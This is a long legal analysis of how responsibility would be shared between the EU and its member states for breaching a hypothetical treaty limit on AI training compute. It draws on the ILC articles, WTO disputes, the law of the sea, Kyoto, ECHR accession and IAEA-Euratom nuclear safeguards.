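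How much a duty to prevent requires depends on the treaty's wording. Often it requires a proper effort. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had to use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide in Bosnia, but did not have to succeed. Under such a duty, A could defend itself by showing that it ran a sensible inspection programme and that the company had deceived everyone. An authority that never inspected the site would struggle to make this defence. If the treaty instead obliged each party to ensure that no run exceeded the limit, A would be in breach if one did, however hard its inspectors had worked.

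The EU can also have a duty to achieve a result. The International Law Commission notes that an organisation may have such a duty whether it takes the necessary action itself or its members do. The EU would then answer for a breach at a data centre even if only national inspectors may enter it.

Under Article 12, the breach of a duty to prevent an event begins when the event occurs. In the invented case, the breach would begin around the twelfth day, when the run passed 10^24 operations. Before then, Japan could complain only if the treaty contained a separate duty to inspect.

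Japan could complain about the run even if the run had not harmed it in particular, because Article 49 lets any member of a group complain if the obligation protects a collective interest of the group. The commentary gives a treaty on the common environment as an example, and a training limit would almost certainly qualify. Japan could demand that the run stop and not be repeated. If the run was already over, the parties might well disagree about whether remedying the breach required deleting the model.

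### What the 2011 articles settle

The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in 2011 without deciding what to do with them. The International Law Commission, which drafted them, warned that it had found little practice to build on, so the articles "do not necessarily yet have the same authority" as its articles on state responsibility.

These rules settle part of the hypothetical case. Under Article 6, an organisation answers for the conduct of its organs and agents, so the AI Office's acceptance of the form is the EU's own conduct. The inspectorate belongs to A, so its failure to visit is A's conduct, at least under the ordinary rules. The same conduct can be attributed to both the EU and A.

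Under Article 7, the conduct of national staff whom a state places at an organisation's disposal counts as the organisation's if the organisation has "effective control" over it. In April 1994, for example, the commander of the Belgian contingent in the UN's mission in Rwanda abandoned a camp in Kigali where refugees had gathered. A Brussels court later found that he had acted under Belgium's authority, not the UN's. If the AI Office borrowed A's inspectors and directed them on site, their inspection would probably count as the EU's conduct. A general duty to inspect in an EU regulation does not give the EU that kind of control.

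An organisation can also be responsible for its part in what a state does. Article 14 covers aid or assistance, but only if the organisation knows the circumstances. The AI Office did not know that the company would exceed the limit, so it did not aid a breach. Article 15 covers direction and control, which the International Law Commission thought might include a binding decision that left the member state no discretion. Article 15 does not apply here either, since EU law required A to inspect.

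Article 17 prevents an organisation from using its members to get around its own obligations. During the UN debates, Austria's delegation objected that organisations might escape responsibility by "outsourcing" their actors. Suppose that the EU, bound by the limit of 10^24, ordered national authorities to license training runs of 10^25 for European companies. If it did so to get around the treaty, it would be responsible as soon as it adopted the order, even if nobody had yet trained anything. It would be responsible whether or not the member states were parties to the treaty, so the rule would also cover a treaty that the EU signs alone.

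The protection is much weaker when an injured party seeks to hold a member state responsible for the organisation's breach. Membership alone does not make the state responsible. Under Article 62, it is responsible only if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility, and even then the presumption is that the injured party must try the organisation first. So general international law, like Article 216 of the TFEU, would normally give Japan no claim against A if the EU had signed alone, whereas under a mixed agreement A can breach the treaty in its own right.

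When an organisation and a state are both responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 48 allows the injured party to pursue either. The injured party may not recover more than its loss, and whichever pays may seek a contribution from the other. The commentary gives the example of EU mixed agreements that do not divide responsibility. But Article 48 applies only once it is clear that both are responsible, which is usually what the parties dispute.

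Article 64 gives priority to special rules. The International Law Commission illustrated it with a long-running argument over whether a special rule treats member states as acting for the EU when they carry out its binding laws. It set out the conflicting cases without choosing between them, and lawyers have defended three different answers.

### Responsibility follows competence

The oldest view is that whoever has the power to perform a duty answers for breaching it. On this view, the EU and its members each promise only what they are able to perform, and treaty partners knew this when they accepted a mixed agreement. Violante, in a thesis on attribution and the EU, writes that scholars and people within the EU's institutions widely hold that the division of competences should also guide attribution in international law.

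International law normally ignores such internal matters. A state may not use its own law to justify breaking a treaty, and a 1986 convention, which is not in force, has the same rule for organisations. The best reply is in *Facultative mixity in the international legal order* (Odermatt, 2020), which argues that a country that concludes a mixed agreement implicitly accepts that EU competences matter to some extent, and does so more clearly if the treaty requires a declaration of competence.

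The reply is only partly convincing, because Japan could know that the EU and its member states divide their powers without knowing which powers belong to which. If the EU and A disagreed about that, only the Court of Justice could settle it authoritatively, and Japan might have to wait years for the judgment.

The invented case also shows that competence can be the wrong thing to look for. By adopting the regulation, the EU has probably gained exclusive competence over the training limit, yet it has no inspectors in A. The inspectors belong to A, which can no longer change the limit. A could point to the EU's rules and the EU to A's inspectors. Delgado Casteleiro, in *The International Responsibility of the European Union*, describes this as a fear of treaty partners, that the EU and its members will hide behind each other. (He also wrote the study of declarations of competence.)

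Member states nonetheless have a reason to favor the theory. If responsibility did not follow competence, the EU might argue that it should control a subject internally because it answers for that subject under international law.

### Responsibility follows normative control

The second theory starts from how the EU applies its laws. It has few officials of its own, so national authorities do most of the work. The theory of normative control holds that the EU should answer for them when EU law determines what they do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

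1. When EU law dictates a decision, the national authority has no real choice.
2. The member state cannot change the law on its own, but the EU can.
3. The party that can end a breach should answer for it.

The European Commission argued for a rule of this kind at the United Nations, and legal scholars including Kuijper, Paasivirta, Talmon and Hoffmeister developed it. According to Quirico's *The International Responsibility of the European Union* (2013), the Commission told the drafters of the 2011 articles that the EU's predecessor was not a "classical" international organisation and had law-making powers that other organisations lack.

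The theory helps outsiders by giving them one party to deal with. It also suits the Commission, which would conduct the defence, and no foreign tribunal would have to rule on the EU's internal powers.

The European Court of Human Rights has taken the opposite view. In 1993 Ireland impounded an aircraft that a Turkish company, Bosphorus, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline, as a European sanctions regulation required. The Court held in 2005 that the case still fell within Ireland's jurisdiction, because Irish authorities had seized the aircraft on Irish soil. In a Dutch case in 2009 it went further and held that a state answers for all acts and omissions of its organs, even those that its international obligations require.

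These rulings weaken the theory less than they seem to. The EU was not a party to the human rights convention, so if the Court had attributed the seizure to the EU, the Turkish company would have had nobody to sue. The Court also gave weight to Ireland's lack of choice. It presumed that a state complies with the convention when it merely carries out its EU obligations, as long as the EU protects human rights to an equivalent standard. It found no violation.

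A bigger difficulty is that A disobeyed EU law in the invented case. If the EU is responsible only where EU law dictates what national authorities do, A alone is responsible for the missed inspection. But some defenders of the theory treat national authorities as organs of the EU whenever they apply its law. Under Article 8 of the 2011 articles, an organisation is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions, so on this version the EU would be responsible for the missed inspection as well. Breaches of a training limit would often involve a national failure of this kind, so the two versions of the theory would often lead to opposite conclusions about whether the EU is responsible.

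*Litigating against the European Union and Its Member States* (Hoffmeister, 2010) examined who should respond under the draft articles. Quirico reports that Hoffmeister would ask who committed the breach, who can end it and who bears the obligation. This test is more useful, but here it points to A as well as the EU. A could send officials to switch off the chips, and the EU could fine the company and order it to stop. Both had promised to prevent the run, and both had missed a chance to notice it.

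### Joint responsibility unless the treaty provides otherwise

The third theory is based on who signed. If the EU and A both sign a treaty that does not divide the duties between them, each has promised to fulfil all of those duties, however they choose to share the work.

The main authority is the European Court of Justice's judgment in *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (1994), Case C-316/91. In the Fourth Lomé Convention of 1989, the European Community and its member states had promised 12 billion ecus (the euro's forerunner) to a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The convention called this "the Community's financial assistance". Parliament argued that the Community alone therefore owed the money, that the money belonged in the Community's budget, and that the Council had to consult Parliament about the rules for spending it.

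The Court ruled against Parliament. It found that the Community and its member states had made the promise together and, "in the absence of derogations expressly laid down in the Convention", were jointly liable for every obligation in it. They could decide separately, between themselves, who would carry out the promise, and they had chosen to pay from a fund to which the member states contributed.

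The distinction is sound, and it rebuts much of the competence theory. The power to perform a duty determines whether the EU or its member states carry it out, but a treaty partner needs to know who promised that it would be done.

The ruling is a narrower precedent than its wording suggests. Just before the passage on joint liability, the Court described the convention as "essentially bilateral", with Europe on one side and the remaining countries on the other. The convention often used "the Community" to mean the Community and its members together, for example when it allowed "the Community" to denounce the convention. The International Law Commission quoted the passage on joint liability in its commentary on Article 48 but left out the sentence calling the convention bilateral, which makes the rule look more general than it was. A worldwide AI treaty, by contrast, would list the EU and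 each member state as separate parties.

Development aid was also a field in which both the Community and the member states could make promises. By contrast, the EU has no power to accept limits on a defence ministry's computers, yet joint responsibility would make it answer for breaches of those limits. The best reply is that the EU can avoid this by insisting, before it signs, on a clause that excludes joint responsibility. If it signs without one, it is fairer for Europe than for Japan to bear the uncertainty, because only the Europeans can resolve it. The parties could still dispute whether a declaration of competence counts as an express derogation if the treaty does not give it that effect.

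In the invented case, Japan could pursue the EU, A or both. If responsibility is joint and several, Japan can hold either one to the whole obligation, and the two settle their shares afterwards. Japan could not pursue Austria, which has no inspectors in A and has not breached its own obligation. The training treaty requires each state to prevent runs on its own territory, whereas under the Lomé Convention all the member states owed the aid together.

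In 1992 the ICJ let a claim proceed against one of several governments that had acted together. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had jointly administered Nauru, which sued only Australia over damage from phosphate mining. The court left open whether Australia would have to pay for all the damage or only a share, and the two countries settled before it could decide.

### Who answered at the World Trade Organization

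The best evidence of practice comes from the WTO, because the EU and all its member states belong to it and other members have often sued them. The WTO's founding agreement does not divide responsibility between the EU and its member states. Expert panels give the first ruling in each dispute. The European Community (EC), the EU's predecessor, was the European party when these four disputes began.

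| Dispute (year of the panel's report) | Who was sued | What the complaint was about | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer equipment (1998) | The EC, the United Kingdom and Ireland | Higher duties that British and Irish customs offices charged on network equipment | The EC, for all three |
| Geographical indications (2005) | The EC | An EC regulation on regional food names, which national authorities helped to apply | The EC |
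| Biotech (2006) | The EC | Delays in approving genetically modified crops, and bans in six member states | The EC |
| Airbus (2010) | The EC, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom | Subsidies to Airbus, many of them from the four governments | The EC led the defence, but all five remained respondents |

In the computer equipment dispute, the United States complained against the EC, the United Kingdom and Ireland to avoid naming the wrong respondent. The EC then declared itself "ready to assume the entire international responsibility" for tariff measures, whether it or a member state had taken them. The competence theory easily explains this, since tariffs were an exclusive EC competence. The International Law Commission points out that it is unclear whether the EC was accepting the customs offices' conduct as its own or only agreeing to bear the consequences. The United States won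 before the panel but lost on appeal, for reasons unrelated to who was responsible.

The dispute over geographical indications provides the clearest support for normative control. The panel accepted the EC's explanation that national authorities carrying out EC law "act de facto as organs of the Community". But this was the EC's own account of its constitution, in a case where the EC was the only respondent and wanted to answer the complaint itself. The panel did not find that a treaty partner must sue the EU rather than the member state.

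The biotech dispute is closest to the invented case. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about, among other things, member states' bans on crops that the EC had already approved. EC law allowed governments to impose such bans provisionally but did not require them, and the EC's own scientific committees had not found evidence to justify them. The complainants still succeeded in holding the EC responsible for the bans, which the panel found broke WTO rules. The competence theory and joint responsibility can both explain this result, but the narrow version of normative control cannot, because EC law had not required the bans.

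The Airbus dispute fits joint responsibility best. The EC argued that it should be the only respondent, but the panel refused to drop the four governments because each was a WTO member in its own right and the EC's responsibility for their actions did not reduce their own obligations. This affected the retaliation that followed. In 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed the United States to retaliate against about $7.5 billion of trade a year. The United States put extra duties on aircraft from the four countries but not from the rest of the EU, and on single malt whisky from the United Kingdom alone.

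In *The 'Odd Couple'*, Delgado Casteleiro and Larik (2013) conclude that member states are "almost invisible" behind the EU at the WTO and that other WTO members have largely come to accept this, but they treat it as an exception to a general rule of joint responsibility. That seems right. The EU volunteers to answer for breaches at the WTO because it runs trade policy. It can usually change the measure at issue, and retaliation falls on trade it regulates.

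A dispute over chip exports under an AI treaty would be similar, and the EU would probably answer for a member state that licensed a forbidden sale. It might also answer for the missed inspection in A, since it could take A to the Court of Justice for ignoring the regulation. If A's defence ministry had carried out the training run, the EU would have little reason to volunteer to answer for it, because it could not inspect the ministry's computers or order the ministry to stop.

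### What a treaty partner can safely assume

Japan should complain to the EU and A at the same time. It can be confident that A answers for its own inspectorate and the EU for the AI Office, and that neither may excuse a breach by citing the EU's founding treaties. The EU might still argue that accepting a complete form was reasonable.

Joint responsibility for the whole breach is likely but not certain. Article 48 and the Airbus panel support it, while Case C-316/91 gives weaker support because the Lomé Convention was essentially bilateral. No international court appears to have held the EU and a member state jointly responsible under a multilateral mixed agreement. Japan should not assume that the EU will volunteer to answer for the breach, as it does at the WTO, or that the 26 other member states owe Japan anything.

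Japan may also have a good claim but no court that can hear it. Only states can be parties to cases at the ICJ, so Japan could sue A there if both had accepted the court's jurisdiction, but it could not sue the EU. A might then object that the court could not rule on A's conduct without also judging the EU, which would not be a party to the case. The Nauru case suggests that this objection would often fail, but the court could take years to decide it.

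Without a tribunal, Japan could resort to countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the responsible party until that party complies. This works well with tariffs but badly with a training limit, because Japan owes that limit to every party and cannot suspend it for the EU alone. It would have to withhold something it can deny to a single party, such as chip-making materials or information about its own laboratories. A country that wants a stronger remedy should insist, before it signs, on a clause that specifies who is responsible for a breach and on a tribunal that can hear claims against both the EU and its member states.

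## Treaties that settle responsibility in advance

Odermatt notes that most mixed agreements contain no rule on how the EU and its members share responsibility, but negotiators have sometimes written one in advance. There are examples in the law of the sea, climate policy, human rights and foreign investment. Under each, Japan would get a different answer about who is responsible for the forbidden training run in member state A, where the AI Office had accepted the developer's plan and the national authority never visited the site.

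### Answer or share the liability

The simplest rule is in Article 6 of the United Nations' *Annex IX. Participation by International Organizations*, which sets the terms on which a body such as the EU may join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The article starts from the competence theory, under which whoever has competence over a matter is responsible for breaches. But any state party may ask the organisation or its members who is responsible for "any specific matter", and they must reply. If they do not reply within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they are jointly and severally liable.

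The rule penalizes the EU and its members if they disagree about who is responsible or fail to answer when asked. Casteleiro would prefer this kind of answer on request to declarations of competence.

In the invented case, Japan would ask the EU and A who was responsible for preventing the run. If each named the other, Japan could hold either of them to the whole obligation. If both named A, only A would answer for it. If they agreed that the EU was responsible for checking the plan and A for inspecting the site, each would answer for its own part. Japan would not have to interpret EU law in any of these situations.

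It would have to do so to challenge an answer on which the Europeans agreed. In 1993 the European side gave the FAO a single, clear answer in its notice, and the Court of Justice later found it wrong. Article 6 has no rule for an agreed answer that is wrong. It also sets no deadline beyond a "reasonable time", which could mean months.

The EU and A might also agree to name whichever of them Japan cannot take to court. Annex IX reduces this risk because its Article 7 extends the convention's system for settling disputes to organisations. The EU may choose the law of the sea tribunal or arbitration, but not the International Court of Justice.

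Joint liability would again be a problem for military computers, since A could make the EU liable for a defence ministry's cluster by refusing to discuss it. The treaty could avoid this by making each member state solely responsible for its own armed forces.

### The tribunal's opinion on fishing

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) applied these provisions in its 2015 advisory opinion for the West African fisheries commission, which had asked who was liable when foreign vessels fished illegally in its members' waters. The tribunal's press release, *Tribunal Delivers Its Advisory Opinion Regarding Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing Activities* (2015), reproduces the answers.

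The tribunal first held that a state answers for offences by ships flying its flag only if it failed to take the necessary measures, including enforcement, to prevent illegal fishing. A training treaty might impose the same kind of duty of effort on A.

The tribunal also considered ships that fish under an agreement between the EU and a West African state. The EU makes these agreements alone, because it has exclusive competence over the conservation of fish stocks. The tribunal held unanimously that the flag state's obligations then become the EU's, and that "only the international organization may be held liable" for breaching the agreement. So if a Spanish trawler fished illegally off Senegal under an EU agreement, Senegal would have a claim against the EU, even though Spain registers and inspects the trawler.

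This may support the view that responsibility follows competence, but the tribunal also relied on the fact that the EU was the only European party to the agreement. The two explanations lead to different results for a mixed treaty, and the tribunal did not choose between them. Its answer also covers only the EU's bilateral agreements in the region, as the Coalition for Fair Fisheries Arrangements, which follows the EU's fishing agreements, observed in *Rights and responsibilities of flag states and coastal states in West Africa* (2015).

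For everything else, the tribunal pointed the West African states to Article 6, which lets them ask who is responsible and hold the EU and its members jointly and severally liable if they get no answer or a contradictory one. No international court appears to have imposed that liability yet. The tribunal took two years to give its opinion, so a country worried about a training run would want an answer from the EU by a deadline rather than from a tribunal.

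### A shared total with published shares

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required the European Community and each of its fifteen member states to keep average emissions in 2008–2012 at 8 per cent below those of a base year, usually 1990. Article 4 allowed them to meet this target jointly and divide the effort as they liked, as long as they notified the UN climate secretariat of each state's share when they ratified.

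They did so in May 2002. Luxembourg accepted a cut of 28 per cent, Germany and Denmark 21 per cent each, and the United Kingdom 12.5 per cent. France and Finland only had to hold their emissions steady, while Spain could increase its emissions by 15 per cent and Portugal by 27 per cent. The shares could not change during the period, and the states that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007 were not part of the arrangement.

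If the fifteen met the total, all of them complied, including any that had exceeded its own share. If they missed it, each member state was responsible, "individually, and together with" the Community, for the level it had notified, but not for another state's excess. An outside country could therefore identify the states at fault by comparing the published lists of shares and emissions. The text is less clear about whether the Community would have answered for the whole shortfall or only alongside each state that had emitted too much.

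The rule on responsibility was not tested, because the fifteen states cut their average emissions by almost 12 per cent, well over the 8 per cent they had promised. An EU decision bound each state to its share whatever the total was, so Austria, Luxembourg and Spain, which emitted more than their shares, bought emission units to cover the difference. The method worked, though partly because the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions.

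Under the Kyoto Protocol, each party kept its own reporting duties. In April 2008 the protocol's compliance committee found that Greece's system for measuring its emissions did not meet the rules, and suspended Greece from emissions trading until November. The committee could do this without deciding anything about the European Community.

This method does not suit a limit on single training runs. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so Germany's cut can make up for Portugal's increase. Thirty training runs of 10^23 operations use as much computation as one run of 3 × 10^24, but only the large run is likely to produce a much more capable model, so restraint in Finland cannot make up for a large run elsewhere.

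The method could work if a treaty limited a total. Suppose the treaty allowed Europe 10^25 operations a year for large training runs, and A's published share was 2 × 10^24. The run in A, at 3 × 10^24, would exceed that share by 10^24. If the other member states together used 6 × 10^24, Europe would be within its total and nobody would be in breach. If they used their full 8 × 10^24, Europe would exceed the total by 10^24, and A would answer for the excess together with the EU.

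Japan would need to know only the shares and the amounts used, not any EU law, but it would have to wait for the accounts. Under the Kyoto Protocol, parties had until November 2015, almost three years after the commitment period ended, to acquire the units they needed. An AI treaty could settle its accounts faster, perhaps every quarter, but this method could not stop a training run in progress. The method would be more useful for a cap on the number of AI chips in Europe, since chips can be counted at any time and a surplus in one country can be moved or switched off.

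### Joining the case as a co-respondent

Article 6(2) of the TEU obliges the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, to which all its member states already belong. Until it does, the European Court of Human Rights rejects complaints against the EU itself. Joining would fill that gap, but a person whose rights have been violated might then not know whether to blame an EU law or the national authority that applied it. The Bosphorus case, in which Irish authorities carried out a European regulation, was of this kind.

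The negotiators solved this by letting the missing party join the case as a co-respondent, with the same duty to comply with the judgment. Article 1(4) of the current text, the Council of Europe's *Final consolidated version of the draft accession instruments* (2023), treats what national authorities do as their own state's conduct, even when they carry out EU law. This rejects normative control as a rule of attribution. But the EU may join a case against a member state if the complaint calls into question whether an EU law is compatible with the convention, notably where the state could have avoided the violation only by disobeying EU law.

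Member states may join a case against the EU only if the alleged fault lies in the EU's founding treaties or rules of equal rank, which the member states themselves agreed.

#### Why the Court of Justice rejected the first draft

Under the first draft, from 2013, the EU or a member state could ask to join a case against the other, and the Strasbourg judges would decide whether the conditions were plausibly met. If they found a violation, they would normally hold both responsible, but could hold only one responsible after hearing their reasons.

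Advocate General Kokott, the member states and the other EU institutions had all found the draft essentially compatible with the founding treaties, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *EU Court opinion a major setback for human rights in Europe*.

The Court of Justice disagreed in Opinion 2/13, of 18 December 2014. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, counts eleven objections in the opinion, two of which directly concern responsibility. To decide who could join a case, the European Court of Human Rights would have had to assess how EU law divides powers between the EU and its member states, a question the Court of Justice regards as its own. It might have had to make the same assessment to hold only one party responsible.

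The Court based this objection partly on a protocol that applies only to the human rights convention, but it has applied the same principle to investment tribunals. A tribunal under an AI treaty therefore probably could not decide for itself whether EU law made the AI Office or a national inspectorate responsible for a training limit.

#### What the 2023 draft changed

Negotiators provisionally agreed in March 2023 on a new draft of the agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights. The new draft requires the Strasbourg court to admit a co-respondent if a reasoned assessment by the EU finds that the conditions are met. The explanatory report calls the EU's conclusion "determinative and authoritative". If the court finds a violation, it must hold the respondent and the co-respondent jointly responsible, and they settle their shares outside that court. When the EU has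 joined a case as co-respondent, the Strasbourg court must also give the Court of Justice time to examine the EU law in question if it has not already done so.

The new draft avoids any ruling on the division of powers, but it gives one side of the dispute a large say in who has to answer. Pergantis (2025), in *Co-respondent Mechanism and Proper Administration of Justice*, compares the mechanism to a revolving door through which the EU and its members could enter and leave at will. The applicant can comment only after the EU has made its assessment, and the EU need not reply. The court can end a co-respondent's participation only if the EU finds that the conditions for it are no longer met.

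Delgado Casteleiro objected that an earlier draft made joining a case voluntary. Applicants could not predict what the EU would do, because it might join one case and stay out of another with very similar facts. The 2023 documents partly address this. The EU and its member states cannot be forced to join, but according to the explanatory report, they will accept an invitation if the EU's own assessment finds the conditions met. Pergantis adds that the package includes a declaration by the EU that it will ask to join in such cases, although the member states have not made one.

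The criticism applies strongly to individual applicants, who have little power to protest if the EU changes its practice. A government such as Japan's could protect itself better by naming both the EU and the member state from the start.

#### Still waiting for the Court of Justice

The 2023 draft is not in force, and one of the Court of Justice's 2014 objections is only partly resolved. The Court refused to let the Strasbourg judges review acts under the EU's foreign and security policy that it could not review itself. The negotiators left the EU to settle this internally. In September 2024 the Court held that EU courts can hear some fundamental rights claims in this field, if the acts at issue do not directly concern political or strategic choices.

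The Commission decided in July 2025 to ask the Court of Justice about the new draft, and lodged the request on 21 November. *Between lights and shadows*, a 2026 analysis in the Italian journal Eurojus, notes that the text may be unfinished, since the negotiators never agreed on foreign and security policy. According to the article, the Court will probably accept the request anyway, but there is a real risk of another negative opinion. The article is more favourable about the changes to joint responsibility, because the Strasbourg court would no longer have reason to interpret the division of powers.

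The Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, argues that the Court should reject this draft too, because the founding treaties' rules on foreign and security policy have not changed since 2014. If he is right, an AI treaty would face the same problem if its tribunal could review the EU's foreign-policy decisions, such as sanctions against a country that trains a forbidden model.

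#### The training run under this procedure

If the AI treaty copied the 2023 draft, A would answer for the missed inspection. The EU probably could not join as a co-respondent, because EU law required the inspection and A could have avoided the breach by obeying that law. The procedure covers failures to act, but only when the fault lies at least partly in an EU rule.

Japan could bring the EU in by arguing instead that the regulation itself was inadequate, because it let the AI Office accept any complete form without checking whether the developer kept to its plan. The EU could then join the case against A, and the tribunal would hold both responsible if it agreed with Japan. Japan could also complain separately about the AI Office's own conduct, for which the EU would answer as an ordinary respondent.

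Japan would not need to prove how EU law divides powers, but it would need to know enough about the regulation to criticise it. The procedure would also be slow, because it starts only once there is a court case, and a reference to the Court of Justice could add many months.

### Who defends and who pays

Regulation 912/2014 settles within the EU which European budget the money comes from when an investor wins a claim, a question the investor has little reason to care about. It applies when an investor from outside the EU brings a claim under an investment treaty to which the EU is a party.

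An earlier arrangement under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, had not worked well. The European Communities and their member states had promised in a statement to tell an investor within 30 days which of them would be the respondent. Delgado Casteleiro notes that investors still sued member states over measures that EU law had required. The Belgian company Electrabel, for example, sued Hungary for ending an electricity contract early. In 2012 the tribunal held that Hungary was not responsible merely for complying with a binding Commission decision. By then Electrabel had spent years suing a state that could not have acted differently, and the tribunal had needed to examine EU law to decide who was responsible.

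The 2014 regulation separates who defends a claim from who pays for it. The EU pays for what its own institutions do and for anything a member state does because EU law requires it. Member states pay for the rest of their own conduct. A government may also accept the cost voluntarily.

A member state normally defends its own measures. But within 45 days of learning of the claim, the Commission may decide that the EU will take over the defence if the EU would bear at least part of the cost or if the claim also concerns EU institutions. The EU can therefore lose a case, pay the investor and recover the money from the member state. If the two disagree about how much each owes, they can go to the Court of Justice without delaying the investor's payment.

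The regulation binds only the EU and its members, so an investor cannot rely on it against them unless the treaty contains a matching clause. CETA has one. If consultations fail, an investor can ask the EU to name the respondent. If the EU does not reply within 50 days, the respondent is the member state when the claim concerns only that state's measures, and the EU when any EU measure is involved. Neither the EU nor the member state may later object that the investor should have sued the other, and the tribunal must accept the choice of respondent.

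Nobody has used that clause, because CETA's investor tribunals are not yet in operation. Experience under the Energy Charter Treaty suggests that without such a clause, investors will bring claims against both the EU and the member states involved. In 2023 the Klesch group, which owns oil refineries, brought separate claims against the EU, Germany and Denmark over a levy on energy companies' high profits. An EU regulation had required the levy, and the two governments had collected it.

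Under these rules, the EU would probably be the respondent in the invented case, because Japan's complaint would include the AI Office's acceptance of the plan. Japan would know who the respondent was within 50 days. If the tribunal ordered compensation, the EU would pay first and could then recover from A the part that resulted from the missed inspection, since EU law had not required A to miss it. Japan would not have to follow the dispute between the EU and A or interpret the regulation.

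Japan, however, would usually care more about stopping the run and securing or deleting the model than about compensation. The rules would be more useful if A later closed the data centre by mistake and its foreign owner demanded compensation under the treaty. A would pay if it had acted on its own, and the EU would pay if an EU regulation had ordered the closure.

### Choosing a rule for each duty

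The table shows how each rule would apply to the training run. The entry for the Kyoto method is based on a yearly total instead of a limit on each run, and the entry for Regulation 912/2014 is based on a treaty with a clause like CETA's.

| Rule | Who would answer | How soon Japan would know | Would Japan have to interpret EU law? | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IX, Article 6 | Whomever the EU and A both name; both of them if they contradict each other or do not reply | After a "reasonable time", or within days if the treaty sets a deadline | No, unless it disputes an agreed answer | Duties of prevention |
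| Kyoto Protocol, Article 4 | Nobody if Europe stays within its total; otherwise A, together with the EU | After the accounts close | No | Limits on a total |
| Co-respondent procedure, 2023 draft | A for the missed inspection; the EU as well if its regulation is at fault | During the court case | Only enough to criticise the regulation | Complaints about EU rules |
| Regulation 912/2014 | The EU defends; the EU and A share the cost | Within 50 days | No | Compensation |

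Annex IX offers the best starting point for duties of prevention. These duties usually involve both an EU rule and a national inspector, and outsiders cannot easily see which of them failed. The treaty should replace the annex's "reasonable time" with a fixed period. In the invented case, a fourteen-day limit would have let Japan get an answer while the chips were still running, if the informant had come forward in the first three weeks. The treaty should also borrow CETA's rule that neither the EU nor the member state may later object that it was the wrong one to sue.

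Delgado Casteleiro prefers a fixed rule to any procedure, because a rule that applies the same way every time gives outsiders more certainty. Under his rule, the EU would answer whenever its own institutions acted or a member state was implementing EU law. His objection is fair for procedures whose result depends on what the EU and its members choose to do. But under his rule Japan might have to argue about whether A was implementing the EU regulation when it failed to carry out an inspection that the regulation required. The default in Annex IX avoids this argument, because it depends only on whether the EU and its members replied and agreed with each other.

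A ban on individual training runs needs the same rule as other duties of prevention, even though it includes a numerical threshold. The Kyoto method of publishing each government's share suits only quantities that Europe can add up and divide, such as chips or total computation. Published shares would also help with a quota of inspections, since each government would know in advance how many it might have to accept.

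The Court of Justice would probably accept a clause that combined Annex IX with CETA's rule. In its 2019 opinion on CETA, it approved the rule on choosing the respondent because the EU, not the tribunal, makes the choice. Under the combined clause, a tribunal would rely either on the answer the EU and its member states agreed on about who is responsible or on their failure to give one, and could hold them responsible without deciding which of them had the power to act.

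## Inspection by two authorities: the nuclear safeguards precedent

A rule on who answers for a breach is useful only if somebody discovers the breach. In the invented case, nobody visited the data centre in member state A, and Japan learned of the training run only from a former employee. An international inspection agency might be more likely to discover a breach, but if the EU also had inspectors, the agency would have to decide how far to rely on them.

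The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, has dealt with this problem in Europe since the 1970s. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, which are accounts and inspections for detecting the diversion of uranium or plutonium to weapons. The European Commission already operated a safeguards system for Euratom's members. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) describes this system as an exclusive competence of Euratom, with the Commission as regulator. The governments had therefore promised to let the IAEA check accounts that they did not keep themselves.

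### The 1973 agreement

The IAEA, Euratom and seven Euratom member states without nuclear weapons signed a safeguards agreement (IAEA document INFCIRC/193) in Brussels on 5 April 1973. It entered into force in February 1977, and its parties now include every EU member state except France, according to *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). The agreement works like an EU mixed agreement because both Euratom and the states are parties.

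The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark...* (1973) gives the states the basic duty of accepting safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory. Euratom does most of the paperwork. Plant operators measure their material and report to Euratom, which keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a list of changes every month.

Nuclear material accounts work like a warehouse's stock records. If part of a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 300, it should hold 400 at the end. If a physical check finds only 398, the missing two kilograms are "material unaccounted for", and the inspectors have to find out whether the cause was a measurement error or theft.

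The IAEA must usually notify both Euratom and the state before its inspectors arrive. It gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants with the most sensitive material and a week for most others, but it may make some routine visits unannounced. Euratom and the states must both accept each inspector. If Euratom repeatedly refuses inspectors and this obstructs inspections, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of selected IAEA member states, can consider the matter.

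The agreement also limits routine inspection, which it measures in person-days (one inspector at a plant for up to eight hours). For a plant that processes plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the larger of its stock and its yearly throughput, in kilograms. A plant with 400 kilograms could receive up to 600 person-days, and one with 1,600 kilograms up to 1,200. A separate rule keeps the maximum for any such plant at 450 or more.

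An AI treaty could use a similar formula based on the number of chips. A limit for each site would avoid the question of whether Europe gets the quota of one party or of 27, at least for routine visits.

### How the IAEA checks Euratom's work

The IAEA may use Euratom's findings, but it must verify them with its own measurements and observations. Under a protocol to the agreement, its inspectors do much of this by watching Euratom's inspectors at work. Both inspectorates normally take samples from the same randomly chosen batches. Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers from inspections the IAEA attended and its reports on the others. If watching is not enough, IAEA inspectors may carry out urgent checks themselves, provided the need for them could not have been foreseen.

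Euratom also has to earn lighter inspection. When the IAEA decides how much to inspect a plant, it considers how promptly Euratom reports, how well those reports match the IAEA's own results, and how independent the plant's operator is of Euratom's system. The agreed limits on inspection at each plant apply only while Euratom keeps up its own inspections and reporting.

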